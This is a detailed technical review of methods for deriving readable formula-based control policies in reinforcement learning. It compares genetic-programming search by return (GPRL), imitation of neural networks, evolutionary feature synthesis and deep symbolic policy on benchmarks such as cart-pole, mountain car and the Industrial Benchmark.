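Surprisingly, a formula with a dozen parts can control a system better than a network with hundreds of adjustable numbers. Hein and colleagues explain that the network had learned the errors of the world model along with the task. Training keeps any change that raises the simulated return, so if the model wrongly predicts that some unusual push will steady the pole, the network may learn to make that push even though it doesn't help on the true system. A short formula can encode few such special cases.

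One method in the thesis shows the effect clearly because it has no fixed policy. At every step, it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest return on the world model and carries out the first action. On cart-pole balancing, it had the lowest penalty on the world model, 1.25 compared with 1.83 for the neural networks, but on the true dynamics its penalty was 4.20, compared with 2.83 for the networks.

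The evidence comparing networks with formulas is less clear-cut. Hein gives the following average penalties over ten runs. The formulas are the best GPRL found at any complexity. In swing-up, an additional task, the policy has to swing the pole up before balancing it.

| Task | Network, world model | Network, true dynamics | GPRL, world model | GPRL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.59 | 43.31 | 41.06 | 42.97 |
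| Cart-pole balancing | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39 | 49 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 5,768 | 6,280 | 5,660 | 6,150 |

If the networks had exploited the world model more than the formulas did, their penalties should rise more on the true dynamics. This happens on cart-pole balancing, where the networks go from having the lower penalty to having the higher one. On the Industrial Benchmark the two increases are about equal, and on mountain car and swing-up the formulas' penalties rise more.

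On mountain car and the Industrial Benchmark, the formulas were already ahead on the world model, where overfitting could only have helped the networks. Hein suggests that on the Industrial Benchmark the training algorithm, which had to adjust thousands of weights, got stuck in a mediocre solution. Some of the formulas' lead is therefore due to poorly trained networks. The 2018 results fit the overfitting explanation better, because the network beat the median formula on the world model in both cart-pole and the Industrial Benchmark.

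Another way to reduce such errors is to make the world model itself a formula. *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (2024) argues that a formula may extrapolate better than a network.

### What ten similar answers tell an engineer

On cart-pole, GPRL's runs produced similar formulas as well as similar scores. The formulas used the same state variables, with coefficients in nearly the same proportions, and often differed only by a common factor that made all the pushes stronger or weaker. Hein and colleagues argue that an engineer who compares the Pareto fronts from ten runs can find recurring ideas and see how much return each extra term adds. This comparison is useful because a single evolved formula may contain terms that survived by accident, and such terms are unlikely to appear in all ten independent searches.

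The Industrial Benchmark shows what there is to read. This is the best policy of complexity 29 in the thesis:

- change in velocity = −v₄ − 0.96
- change in gain = 0.41f₁ + f₄ − 0.59p + 0.77
- change in shift = −4.05h₃ − h₄ + 2.26p + 0.9

Here v is the velocity, f the wear, h the shift, and p an outside demand such as the load on a power plant. Subscripts show how many steps ago a value was recorded, and every variable is rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The first line leaves the velocity unchanged when v₄ is −0.96, which is about 37 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100. It lowers the velocity when v₄ is above that target and raises it when v₄ is below. The third line does the same for the shift, except that its target rises with the demand. The second line raises the gain after periods of high wear. Independent runs in the 2018 study also based the shift on its own recent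 values and the demand.

None of this is visible in a network with a complexity of 43,617. But the agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten used the same world model. If that model predicts the plant's response incorrectly, the formulas from all ten runs can contain the same mistake. The runs also don't always agree. On swing-up, one found an excellent formula of complexity 20, while another found nothing acceptable even at complexity 100.

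Hein also reports a wind farm trial in which domain experts read and discussed GPRL policies for several turbines and selected some for use. The turbines produced about as much power as under policies the experts could not read. He gives no figures and did not test how well the experts understood the formulas. Throughout, he measures interpretability by the complexity count and assumes from the start that this class of policies is interpretable. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021), which applies GPRL to a chemical reactor, likewise assumes that an expert can easily understand a simple equation.

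### Does the result rule out imitation?

Both searches used the same operators and depth limit, and GPRL found formulas within those limits that controlled all three systems. GP could therefore find short formulas good enough for the tasks, but the imitation search measured fitness by action error, which did not favor them. The experiment is strong evidence against using action error as the fitness measure, but much weaker evidence against deriving policies with GP.

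The evidence is clearest on the swing-up task, where Hein counts a penalty below about 50 as success. His source network scored 30.5, but none of the imitations succeeded. Their action error fell steadily as the formulas grew longer, yet from complexity 15 their control became markedly worse than that of GPRL's formulas. Hein observed that reducing the error did not seem to improve performance. If the problem had been that GP could not fit the network closely enough, a closer fit should have helped at least somewhat.

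The best GPRL formula for the same task suggests why matching actions is a poor guide:

force = −0.76x − 0.2θ + 1.34/(x + v + 5.51θ + ω)

The letters mean the same as in the cart-pole example, and v is the cart's velocity. When the sum in the denominator passes through zero, the force jumps from the strongest possible push in one direction to the strongest in the other. Shifting that jump slightly may make little difference to the pole, but the action error is then as large as possible in every state between the old boundary and the new one. A smooth compromise that pushes weakly near the boundary would have a lower error, even though the pole may need a firm push there. The common factor by which the cart-pole formulas differed is a milder case. A formula that pushes one and a half times as hard as the network has a large error in almost every state, though it may balance the pole just as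 well.

Several design choices also put imitation at a disadvantage. The samples came only from the source network's own episodes, so this was behaviour cloning, without the additional states that DAgger supplies. The network had also learned on an imperfect model, so a faithful copy would reproduce any errors it had learned there. Finally, the authors ranked the imitations by action error, although they had a world model that could have estimated the return of every formula on the front. Selecting by that estimate would have taken little extra work and might have removed the worst failures.

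The study did not vary these choices, so how much they matter is unknown. In the thesis, which used smaller source networks and some other different settings, the best median error on mountain car fell from 0.028 to 0.0067, so some networks may be easier to copy than others. On the Industrial Benchmark, imitation also failed with the smaller network.

The advice to evolve a formula for return, without the network, holds for an engineer who has a world model and a reward function and only wants a good short controller. It does not hold for someone who needs to know what an existing network does, because the only connection between a GPRL formula and the network is that both were trained on the same model, and a formula with a higher return than the network must sometimes act differently from it. The study compared policies only by their return on the true dynamics, and did not measure how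 often the imitations chose the network's actions there. Imitation also needs no reward function once a good policy exists. Researchers have continued to use imitation, for example in *S-REINFORCE* (2023), which fits formulas to a network's action probabilities while the network is still training.

### Eight methods and a cart-pole built from cheap parts

The follow-up dropped imitation and asked how GPRL compares with other ways of designing a controller. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded transitions of cart-pole balancing and let none of them experiment on the true dynamics. The penalties are on the thesis's scale:

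| Method | Form of the policy | World model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | linear formula | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID controller | formula with integrals and derivatives | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | network that estimates returns | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Planning at every step | none | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural policy | network | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, fixed structure | if-then rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
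| Fuzzy rules, evolved structure | if-then rules | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| GPRL | formula | 1.88 | 2.71 |

Linear quadratic regulators and PID controllers come from classical control theory. A linear quadratic regulator treats the system as linear and uses the linear policy that minimizes a penalty that grows with the square of the state and the action. A PID controller is a PD controller with an extra term for accumulated past error. Fuzzy rules are if-then statements whose conditions can be partly true, so the policy blends their outputs.

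All three methods that learn rules or formulas beat the classical controllers on the true dynamics and did at least as well as the neural policy. The differences between the three are small. Neural fitted Q iteration did much worse. Its value in the table is for networks selected with the help of the world model, and without this selection its penalty was 15.5.

The two linear formulas are worth comparing:

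- linear quadratic regulator: 38.8θ + 10.1ω + 2.8x + 3.9v
- GPRL: 6.98θ + 2ω + x + 0.94v

The GPRL formula has a complexity of 13 and penalties of 2.00 on the world model and 2.73 on the true dynamics. Hein and colleagues note that the angle has 3.8 times the weight of the angular velocity in the regulator and 3.5 times in the evolved formula. The resemblance is only partial, because the cart's position, relative to the angle, has about twice as much weight in the GPRL formula as in the regulator. Still, the regulator, a textbook method that needs no evolution, produced a formula of the same shape from the same data. Its penalty is somewhat higher, as expected, because it minimised a different objective, while GPRL minimised the penalty reported in the table. On cart-pole balancing, evolution therefore improves modestly on a formula that engineers already know how to compute. The regulator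 assumes linearity, so it would work less well on swing-up, where the useful formula contains a quotient.

For the hardware test, Hein and colleagues built a cart-pole with an ultrasonic distance sensor and an inexpensive angle sensor. The readings were noisy, and the velocities had to come from differences between successive positions. To make up for this, the policy could use the last ten values of the angle, the position, the two velocities and the action, 50 inputs in all. The log came from a person who drove the cart with a game pad for about 17,000 time steps. Two neural networks learned the velocities from these data, and GPRL evolved a formula on the resulting world model:

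force = 25θ₀ − θ₉/(0.65 + ω₈) + x₇ + v₁

where the small numbers again count steps into the past. The formula balanced the pole at the first attempt. GP had chosen five of the 50 inputs and had learned from a human player's log, without a single trial on the machine, which is the situation that the turbine operators are in. It remains a demonstration with one formula. Hein and colleagues did not report a penalty for it or a failure rate, and they did not run a neural policy on the same hardware.

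An engineer can see that the current angle dominates the formula, and can also see where the formula might fail. If the angular velocity from eight steps earlier comes close to −0.65, the denominator approaches zero and the cart receives a violent push. The engineer can check the log before switching the machine on to see whether the pole ever moves at that speed while it is nearly upright.

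## 2020: deriving a policy from a network by evolving features

Hein and colleagues had concluded that GP can imitate a neural network only on small and simple problems, and recommended evolving formulas to maximize return instead. Zhang, Zhou and Lin (2020), in *Interpretable policy derivation for reinforcement learning based on evolutionary feature synthesis*, objected that this does not derive a formula from a network that already works, which was their goal. Their source networks came from methods such as deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return of each action. They went back to imitation, but used a kind of GP that evolves the parts of a formula and combines them by ordinary regression.

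On all four tasks, the resulting policies earned higher returns than both the source networks and the imitations found by tree-based GP. They probably outperformed the networks partly because the program chose its mathematical operators by testing policies on the task, so reward influenced the search. Close imitation can't explain the improvement, because a perfect copy of a network would earn the same return as the network.

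### Evolving the parts of a formula

Evolutionary feature synthesis (EFS) began as a general regression method. Arnaldo, O'Reilly and Veeramachaneni (2015), in *Building Predictive Models via Feature Synthesis*, designed it to find formulas faster than GP does. In ordinary GP, each member of the population is a complete formula. In EFS, each member is a *feature*, a small expression such as ω² or θ/v, and the population as a whole makes up one formula:

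score = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The h's are the features and the w's are weights. Evolution only has to find the features, because linear regression computes the weights directly. This avoids the trouble random constants cause in the original form of GP.

The features contain variables and operators but no constants, so EFS can build |v| in one step but has no direct way to build |v − 0.02|. Sometimes the weights make up for this. For example, the term sin(α + 0.58) in Kubalík and colleagues' robot-arm formula equals 0.84 sin α + 0.55 cos α, which is a weighted sum of the features sin α and cos α.

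The population starts with the original variables. The program creates new features by applying an operator to one or two existing ones. If x₁ + x₂ is already in the population, a single division can produce x₃/(x₁ + x₂). Arnaldo and colleagues measure a feature's size by counting its variables and operators, so this one has size 5, the largest they allowed. The original variables always stay in the population, so the formula fits the training data at least as well as a linear one.

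Deciding which features to keep is harder, because a feature that is useful alone may add nothing to the others. Arnaldo and colleagues used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They repeated the fit with weaker and weaker penalties. A feature ranked high if it had a nonzero weight in many of these fits and those fits were accurate.

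The ranking went wrong when two features were nearly duplicates. In one run, cos x₂ and e^(cos x₂) had a correlation of 0.975, and the credit was split between them. They ranked ninth and eleventh. Only eight places were available, so the program dropped both, although it needed one of them, and the training error nearly tripled in that generation. Arnaldo and colleagues then discarded every new feature whose correlation with a parent exceeded 0.95, which made the results more consistent from run to run. On six datasets, including the heating needs of buildings and the release years of songs, EFS tied with small neural networks for the best average rank.

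### From recorded actions to scores

To copy a policy with EFS, Zhang and colleagues run the source network on the task and record each state and the action the network took. For each possible action, they then make a column of labels, with 1 where the network took that action and 0 elsewhere. Mountain car has three actions, so it has three columns. EFS evolves a separate formula for each column, and the derived policy computes all the formulas and takes the action whose formula gives the highest score.

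The 0/1 labels don't record whether the second-best action was almost as good as the chosen one or disastrous. A network trained by Q-learning could supply this information, because it estimates a return for every action. But the labels work for any network that chooses among a fixed set of actions, including those Zhang and colleagues trained with Q-learning and with policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly.

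The search for each action's formula repeats four steps for 50 generations:

1. Compose new features by applying random operators to existing ones, up to a size of 8.
2. Give every feature an F-statistic, (n − 2) × r²/(1 − r²), where r is the feature's correlation with the label and n is the number of recorded states.
3. Keep the original variables and the features with the highest F, up to ten of them, and discard the rest.
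4. Fit the weights by least squares, so that the scores come as close as possible to the labels.

A high F means that the feature correlates with the label, positively or negatively. Unlike LASSO, the F-statistic scores each feature separately. Near-duplicates therefore no longer eliminate each other, but both can be selected even though they carry almost the same information. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the correlation filter that Arnaldo and colleagues had added. A feature that would correct the errors of the others can also be dropped if it has little correlation with the label by itself.

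Such a policy is easier to follow when its scores are short. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) has an unusually clear example, although its formulas come from a trained transformer rather than from evolution. One simulated grazing creature has a policy with four scores: the amount of grass to the left, ahead and to the right, and the creature's age on a standard scale. It goes where there is the most grass if that amount exceeds its age. Each score is a single variable, whereas a score from EFS can contain all the original variables plus ten features of up to eight parts each.

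### One generation by hand

Suppose a source network for mountain car coasts when the car is slow and accelerates in the direction of travel when it is fast. This isn't a good way to drive the car, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Six recorded states, with velocity in hundredths and position left out, give these labels for coasting:

| Velocity v | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
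| Network's action | left | left | coast | coast | right | right |
| Label for "coast" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The population starts with v alone. Since the network coasts equally at −1 and 1, v has no correlation with the label, and its F is 0. The program draws two operators, square and absolute value, and applies them to v to get v² and |v|. For v² the squared correlation r² is 0.617, so F = 4 × 0.617/0.383, or about 6.5. For |v| it is 0.75, so F = 4 × 0.75/0.25 = 12. If there is room for only one new feature, the program keeps |v| and drops v². The feature |v| also ranks above v² for the other two actions.

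Least squares then gives the three scores:

- accelerate left: −0.17 − 0.18v + 0.25|v|
- coast: 1.33 − 0.5|v|
- accelerate right: −0.17 + 0.18v + 0.25|v|

At v = 1 they are about −0.10, 0.83 and 0.26, so the policy coasts. At v = 2 they are −0.02, 0.33 and 0.69, so it accelerates right. The policy picks the same action as the network in all six states.

Without |v|, the best linear score for coasting is 0.33 everywhere. The score for accelerating in the direction of travel is at least 0.51 in every recorded state, so the linear policy never coasts. Linear regression on 0/1 labels often fails to predict a middle category in this way, and adding a single nonlinear feature can correct the problem.

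The example also shows a weakness of the error measure. If the program had kept v² instead of |v|, the policy would still have matched the network in all six states, but its mean squared error would have been 0.054 rather than 0.040. The two policies differ only in the speed at which they switch from coasting to accelerating, which is 1.62 with |v| and 1.69 with v². No recorded state lies between these values.

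### Choosing operators by reward

Zhang and colleagues began with 19 operators: the four arithmetic operations, negation, remainder, maximum, minimum, the logistic function, three logarithms, square, cube, square root, cube root, sine, cosine and absolute value. A large set makes more features possible, but most random combinations are then useless. Experts could choose suitable operators for a given task, but Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that works without experts, who may overlook an operator that performs unexpectedly well.

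The 19 operators have 524,288 possible subsets, too many to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searches for a good one. Each candidate is a string of 19 zeros and ones that marks each operator as absent or present. To evaluate a candidate, the program runs EFS with only those operators for two fifths of the usual generations. The resulting policy then plays a fifth of the usual test episodes, and its reward becomes the candidate's fitness. With the main experiment's settings, each candidate gets 20 generations and 20 episodes. Crossover and mutation produce new strings, and tournaments decide which survive.

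The four source networks and the operators that survived were:

| Task | Neurons in the network's hidden layers | Operators kept besides +, −, × and ÷ |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 256, 256 | remainder, logistic, ln, log₂, log₁₀, square |
| Mountain car | 256, 256 | ln, log₂, square root, cube root, sine |
| Acrobot | 32 | maximum, ln, square, square root, sine, cosine |
| Industrial Benchmark | 64 (five layers), 32 | remainder, minimum, log₂, square, sine, absolute value |

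Some of these choices make physical sense. The cart-pole set lacks sine and cosine, although both appear in the equations of a swinging pole. Episodes normally end when the pole leans 12 degrees, and up to that point the sine of the angle differs from the angle in radians by less than 1 per cent. Other choices look like accidents. The three logarithms in the cart-pole set differ only by a constant factor, which the regression weight absorbs. They may have survived because extra copies make the program draw a logarithm more often, or because they did no harm. A single set of evolved operators is therefore weak evidence about the task.

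### Four tasks, with an easier kind of action

The cart-pole and mountain-car networks were far larger than those of Hein and colleagues. If every neuron has an offset, the cart-pole network has 67,586 adjustable numbers, compared with 171 in 2018. All four tasks had discrete actions. In the Industrial Benchmark, the policy chose among 27 actions, one for each combination of lowering, holding or raising the three controls. Each Industrial Benchmark episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the penalty at each step was the fuel consumption plus three times the wear. Cart-pole episodes could last 1,001 steps, about twice the limit in Gymnasium.

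Discrete actions remove one of the difficulties from 2018, because a policy can no longer push in the right direction with the wrong strength. The networks also did not learn on an imperfect world model. The study shows that imitation can work under these conditions, but it did not repeat the 2018 test on the continuous version of the Industrial Benchmark, where imitation had failed.

Zhang and colleagues compared EFS with the source network and with four other ways of copying it:

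- tree-based GP, with trees up to 25 levels high
- linear regression
- a decision tree of unlimited depth
- the five-nearest-neighbours method, which finds the five recorded states most similar to the current one and follows the majority of their actions

They ran EFS and GP 30 times per task, for 50 generations each, and every final policy then played 100 episodes.

EFS earned the highest rewards on all four tasks. Linear regression did well on cart-pole but poorly on mountain car and the acrobot. The decision tree and the nearest-neighbours method performed similarly. Zhang and colleagues say that both memorise the network's behaviour accurately and are therefore limited by its performance. EFS took 2.7 to 15.9 times as long to train as GP, depending on the task. Arnaldo and colleagues had promoted EFS for its speed, but imitating a policy requires a separate evolutionary run for each action.

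### Similar errors, different returns

GP and EFS had similar training errors on all four tasks, but the EFS policies earned significantly more reward. EFS also controlled better with the selected operators than with the full set, even though it fitted the network's actions less closely, especially on cart-pole.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that formulas built from unsuitable operators can fit the recorded actions without capturing the pattern behind them, and then fail in other situations. This is plausible, particularly for GP. A tree 25 levels high is complex enough to produce odd actions in states that the network never visited, and the recordings came only from the network's own episodes, as in 2018.

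But some mismatch would remain even if the recordings covered every state, because only the order of the scores decides the action. As in the example with v² and |v|, the error can change while every recorded decision stays the same. Counting how often each policy chose the network's action, a measure of fidelity, would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues reported only squared error and reward.

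Hein had seen a similar mismatch on the cart-pole swing-up. In both studies, choosing a formula by its training error could easily have meant picking one of the worse controllers.

### How a copy can beat its source

Zhang and colleagues wrote that EFS exceeded their expectations by outperforming the networks, and suggested that operator selection was the cause. In their introduction, they credit operator selection with making EFS outperform both the networks and the standard models in every environment. Operator selection uses the task's reward rather than the network's actions, so their method mixes derivation with direct search. It chooses the available operators by reward and combines them by imitating the network.

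Tuning the operators takes a substantial amount of reward information. If the genetic algorithm kept 20 operator sets and ran for ten rounds, for example, it would need 4,000 episodes. The comparison with GP also favors EFS, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the operators to the rewards of EFS policies. Operators tuned to the rewards of GP policies might have narrowed the gap.

The source networks probably also left room for improvement. For cart-pole and mountain car, training stopped as soon as the network reached a target reward over 100 consecutive episodes, so the network was not necessarily the best possible. A smooth formula that copies its general tendency may leave out some of its mistakes, as a trend line leaves out noise. This explanation fits linear regression's good result on cart-pole, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the robustness of simple models.

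On the Industrial Benchmark, the trained network used only five of its 27 actions. The other 22 are labelled 0 in every recorded state, so the data contain no examples of when to use them. Zhang and colleagues print formulas for only the five actions and note that the derived policy will not try the others. The derived policy averaged −1,981 over 100 episodes. Five actions may be enough for good control, but a network that uses so few is a weak standard to beat and is easier to copy than one that uses all 27.

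Hein and colleagues had claimed that direct search finds better controllers than imitation does. Zhang and colleagues compared imitations with one another and with the network they imitated, but not with a formula evolved for return. Their results show that EFS produces more useful imitations than tree-based GP, but not whether a search that used the reward throughout would have done better still.

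In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) later criticised the method for depending on a pre-trained network, which limits its use where a policy has to learn as it acts. Operator selection strengthens this criticism. A program that can play thousands of episodes to choose its operators could use those episodes to score whole formulas, so it wouldn't strictly need the network. But the people who run turbines, whom Hein and colleagues had in mind, have logs and can't test policies freely on the machine, so they would have to leave out operator selection or run it on a world model.

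### Adding evolved features one at a time

A policy derived in this way can be long. For cart-pole, it has one score for each of the two actions, and the settings allow each score up to four original variables and ten evolved features of eight parts each, or 84 parts before counting the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a simplification procedure. It ranks the evolved features of the best policy found by p-value, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance. It then starts with a linear model of the original variables, adds the evolved features in rank order, and refits the weights after each addition. This produces a series of policies from which a user can choose.

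The series resembles a Pareto front but is less reliable, because every policy in it is a shortened version of the same long one, and a different short policy may be better. Adding features also doesn't always help. On cart-pole and the Industrial Benchmark, policies with few evolved features performed better than those of medium length. Because the ranking considers features one by one, some of the features added early may nearly duplicate each other.

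The acrobot needed at least four evolved features for a reasonable result. In mountain car, the most striking case, the linear policy had an average return of about −195, which is close to complete failure if the usual limit of 200 steps applied. One evolved feature raised the return to −119.

Mountain car does not need a nonlinear policy, because linear scores can express the rule of accelerating in the direction of travel. The score for accelerating right is the velocity, the score for accelerating left is its negative, and the score for coasting is a low constant. The linear policy of Kohler and colleagues comes close to this rule at most speeds. The return of −195 is therefore a failure of the least-squares fit to the network's actions. The evolved feature improved the imitation, but it might have been unnecessary if the linear policy had been chosen by its return.

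A score of −119 also falls short of the usual standard for solving the task, an average of −110 or better over 100 episodes (Custode and Iacca, 2020, *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*). In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), the smallest decision tree fitted by behaviour cloning to a different network scored −117.4, and a tree of size 7 reached −107.7. The smallest tree presumably has a single test, which must concern velocity. If the push depended only on position, it would act like an extra slope, and the car would lose on the way back whatever energy it had gained on the way out. One evolved feature therefore brought the linear policy to about the level of a single test of the car's direction.

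### What "comparable interpretability" compares

Zhang and colleagues conclude that EFS is about as interpretable as tree-based GP. They base this on the height of the expression trees and the sum of the depths of all their leaves. In the second measure, a variable deep inside a formula counts for more than one near the top. For a policy with several scores, they add up each measure across the scores. EFS trees were significantly shallower on every task except mountain car. Their sum of leaf depths was significantly lower on cart-pole and similar on the other three tasks.

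The settings explain some of this. The GP trees could grow to 25 levels, while no EFS feature could have more than eight parts, so EFS policies had little room to become deep. A stricter limit on GP would have made its trees shallower too, though perhaps with lower reward. Being comparable to GP is also a modest achievement when GP formulas can be 25 levels deep, whereas Hein and colleagues had limited theirs to five.

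The sum of leaf depths has a further problem, because it hardly registers stacked functions. If the root counts as depth 0, sin(cos(sin θ)) has one leaf at depth 3 and scores 3. The formula 3θ + ω + 0.5x has five leaves and scores 12, although it is much easier to follow. Custode and Iacca use a measure from earlier work that adds

- 0.2 for every variable, constant and operation
- another 0.5 for every operation
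- another 3.4 for every operation that isn't arithmetic
- another 4.5 each time one such operation directly follows another

and then subtracts 0.2, so that a constant scores zero. On this measure 3θ + ω + 0.5x scores 3.6, while sin(cos(sin θ)) scores more than 12 even before the penalty for stacking. The choice of measure matters for EFS in particular, since the method builds its features by applying one operator to the result of another. An example from Arnaldo and colleagues, in a model that predicts the heating needs of buildings, is sin(sin(sin(sin x₂))), one of 19 terms.

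Arnaldo and colleagues described such models as readable and set the size limit of 5 so that experts could interpret the features. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 8. Neither group asked experts or anyone else to read the results.

Zhang and colleagues do show that at least one of their policies is easy to write down and run. They printed a cart-pole controller as a single function of the four state variables, with its numbers rounded to three decimal places, and converted it into a few lines of Python. Over 100 episodes, it kept the pole up for an average of 993 out of a possible 1,001 steps, about as well as before rounding. An engineer could copy this controller by hand into a simple device that has no software for neural networks, even without understanding why it works.

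## From 2021: formulas chosen by reward, with or without a source network

Zhang and colleagues had used reward to choose the operators but found the formulas by imitation. From 2021 several groups judged whole formulas by the return they earn, as GPRL had done in 2018, but on harder tasks and without a world model. Some still used a neural network to propose formulas, control part of the machine during the search, or estimate returns, while others used none.

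### A network that writes formulas

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced GP with a recurrent network that generates formulas one symbol at a time, a method they call deep symbolic policy. Only the formula controls the system, and the network never receives the system's state.

To write 3θ + ω, the network starts with the plus sign at the root of the tree, then writes the left branch (×, 3, θ) and finally the right branch (ω). At each step it assigns a probability to every symbol in its library, based on the symbols already chosen, and the program draws one. The program generates a batch of formulas this way, runs each on the task, and scores it by its average return. It then adjusts the network to make high-scoring formulas more likely. After the search, numerical methods tune the constants.

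An ordinary policy gradient would raise the average score of the formulas. But the user keeps only the best one, so a network that writes one excellent formula and 99 useless ones is worth more than a network that writes a hundred mediocre ones. Landajuela and colleagues therefore used a *risk-seeking* gradient. The program sets a threshold q near the top of the batch, ignores every formula below it, and changes the network's weights in the direction

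(1/k) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the k formulas above the threshold, Rᵢ is a formula's return, and pᵢ is the probability with which the network wrote it.

This kind of search can get stuck early. If the network begins nearly every formula with a plus sign after a few batches, it rarely tries a different first symbol. Landajuela and colleagues added a bonus for varied choices and adjusted the network's initial probabilities.

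### Anchoring

The search is much harder when a robot has several motors. The bipedal walker, a simulated two-legged robot, has four. With four random formulas it falls over almost at once, and the fall doesn't show which formula caused it. If one formula in a thousand is good enough for a given joint, only one set of four in a trillion is good enough for all the joints.

Landajuela and colleagues' solution, *anchoring*, uses a trained network as a stand-in for the missing formulas:

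1. Train a neural network to control all four joints.
2. Search for a formula for the first joint while the network controls the other three. A candidate's score is the return of this mixed policy.
3. Fix the best formula, and search for one for the second joint while the network controls the remaining two.
4. Continue until the fourth joint has its formula, and discard the network.

Under the same assumption, the four searches together need to try some thousands of formulas instead of a trillion.

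The score does not reward likeness to the network, although Landajuela and colleagues describe the method as distilling it. The first formula may move its joint quite differently from the network, provided that the other three joints can compensate. The finished policy probably keeps some of the network's gait, since each formula had to work alongside what was left of the network, but the method does not measure how much. The order of the steps also creates a risk, because the search chooses the first formula to work with a network that is later removed.

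### Eight tasks and ten methods

Landajuela and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with continuous actions against networks from seven standard training algorithms (DDPG, TRPO, A2C, PPO, ACKTR, SAC and TD3). They reported that the formulas beat all seven on average rank and on average normalised reward. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, later set the published scores of these formulas beside their own measurements of tuned networks from a public collection. They added their own method, ESPL, which comes up again below. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes:

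| Task | Actions | Best of seven networks | Formula fitted to a network's actions | Deep symbolic policy | ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −145 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 |
| Double pendulum | 1 | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 893 | −19 | 892 | 890 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 277 | 56 | 261 | 284 |
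| Hopper | 3 | 2,744 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 314 | −111 | 312 | 309 |

Deep symbolic policy no longer leads in this comparison. Its average rank among the ten methods is 4.6, behind TD3 at 2.9, SAC at 3.0, ESPL at 3.5 and TRPO at 4.1. The formulas' scores are the same as in 2021, so the difference presumably comes from better networks. Ranks are also a crude measure here, because they separate methods whose scores are nearly equal. On the pendulum swing-up, the methods ranked one to eight all scored between 890.1 and 892.9, a negligible difference. The gap that matters is on the hopper, a one-legged robot, where the formula scored about 23 per cent less than the best network.

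The fitted formulas are the nearest thing in the table to derivation. They come from the same kind of formula-writing network, but this time it earned its reward for matching the recorded actions of the best available source network, and the formula with the lowest error won. The result was useless on most of the tasks. Cart-pole is the clearest case, because ESPL keeps the pole up for all 1,000 steps with

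force = 17.17θ + 1.2ω

which a search over ordinary operators could easily have written down. The search for a low action error settled on something else, and the pole fell after about 212 steps. The 2018 comparison had the same outcome with GP, so the trouble doesn't lie in GP. But both comparisons relied on behaviour cloning and chose formulas by action error alone. Mountain car was again the exception, with a fitted formula that beat six of the seven networks.

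### Letting the formula take part in training

*S-REINFORCE*, by Dutta, Wang and colleagues, still fits formulas to imitate a network, but also uses them to train it. The network outputs a probability for each action and learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. From episode 400, GP fits formulas to these probabilities every tenth episode, using only the states of the latest episode. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the formulas choose the actions in every tenth episode, and the network learns from those episodes.

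Because the formula, not the network, chose those actions, the program multiplies each action's contribution by the network's probability of choosing it divided by the formula's. If the network gave an action a probability of 0.8 and the formula gave it 0.5, the action counts 1.6 times. This correction, called importance sampling, becomes erratic when the two policies disagree strongly. Returns on two of the tasks dipped soon after episode 500, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to badly fitted formulas.

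After 2,000 episodes the average rewards, over five runs, were:

| Task | With formulas | REINFORCE alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 200) | 198.1 | 188.6 |
| Acrobot | −109.9 | −161.5 |
| Lunar lander | −274.9 | −294.7 |

Both lunar landers failed badly, and plain REINFORCE is a weak baseline compared with SAC or TD3. The scores are for the learning agent, which used its network to act in all but about 130 of the 2,000 episodes. Dutta and colleagues give no separate scores for the formulas they print.

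The formulas are still interesting to read. For cart-pole, the probability of a push to the right is 0.48 + 2θ + 0.595ω, where θ is the pole's lean to the right in radians and ω is its angular velocity in radians per second. An upright, motionless pole is pushed left or right with nearly equal probability. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and falls at 0.5 radians per second, the probability of a push to the right is 0.98. If it falls at 1 radian per second, the formula gives 1.275, and the formula for a push to the left gives −0.275. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, which is strange because it raises the chance of the wrong push when the correct one matters most.

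The acrobot formulas contain a single variable, apparently the speed j of the driven joint. The probability of positive torque is

0.59 + 0.155j + 0.31 cos(j − 1.976)

which exceeds 1 at j = 2 and is 0.07 at j = −2, where negative torque has a probability of 0.92. So the policy pushes the joint in the direction in which it is already turning. That is the acrobot's version of force = velocity.

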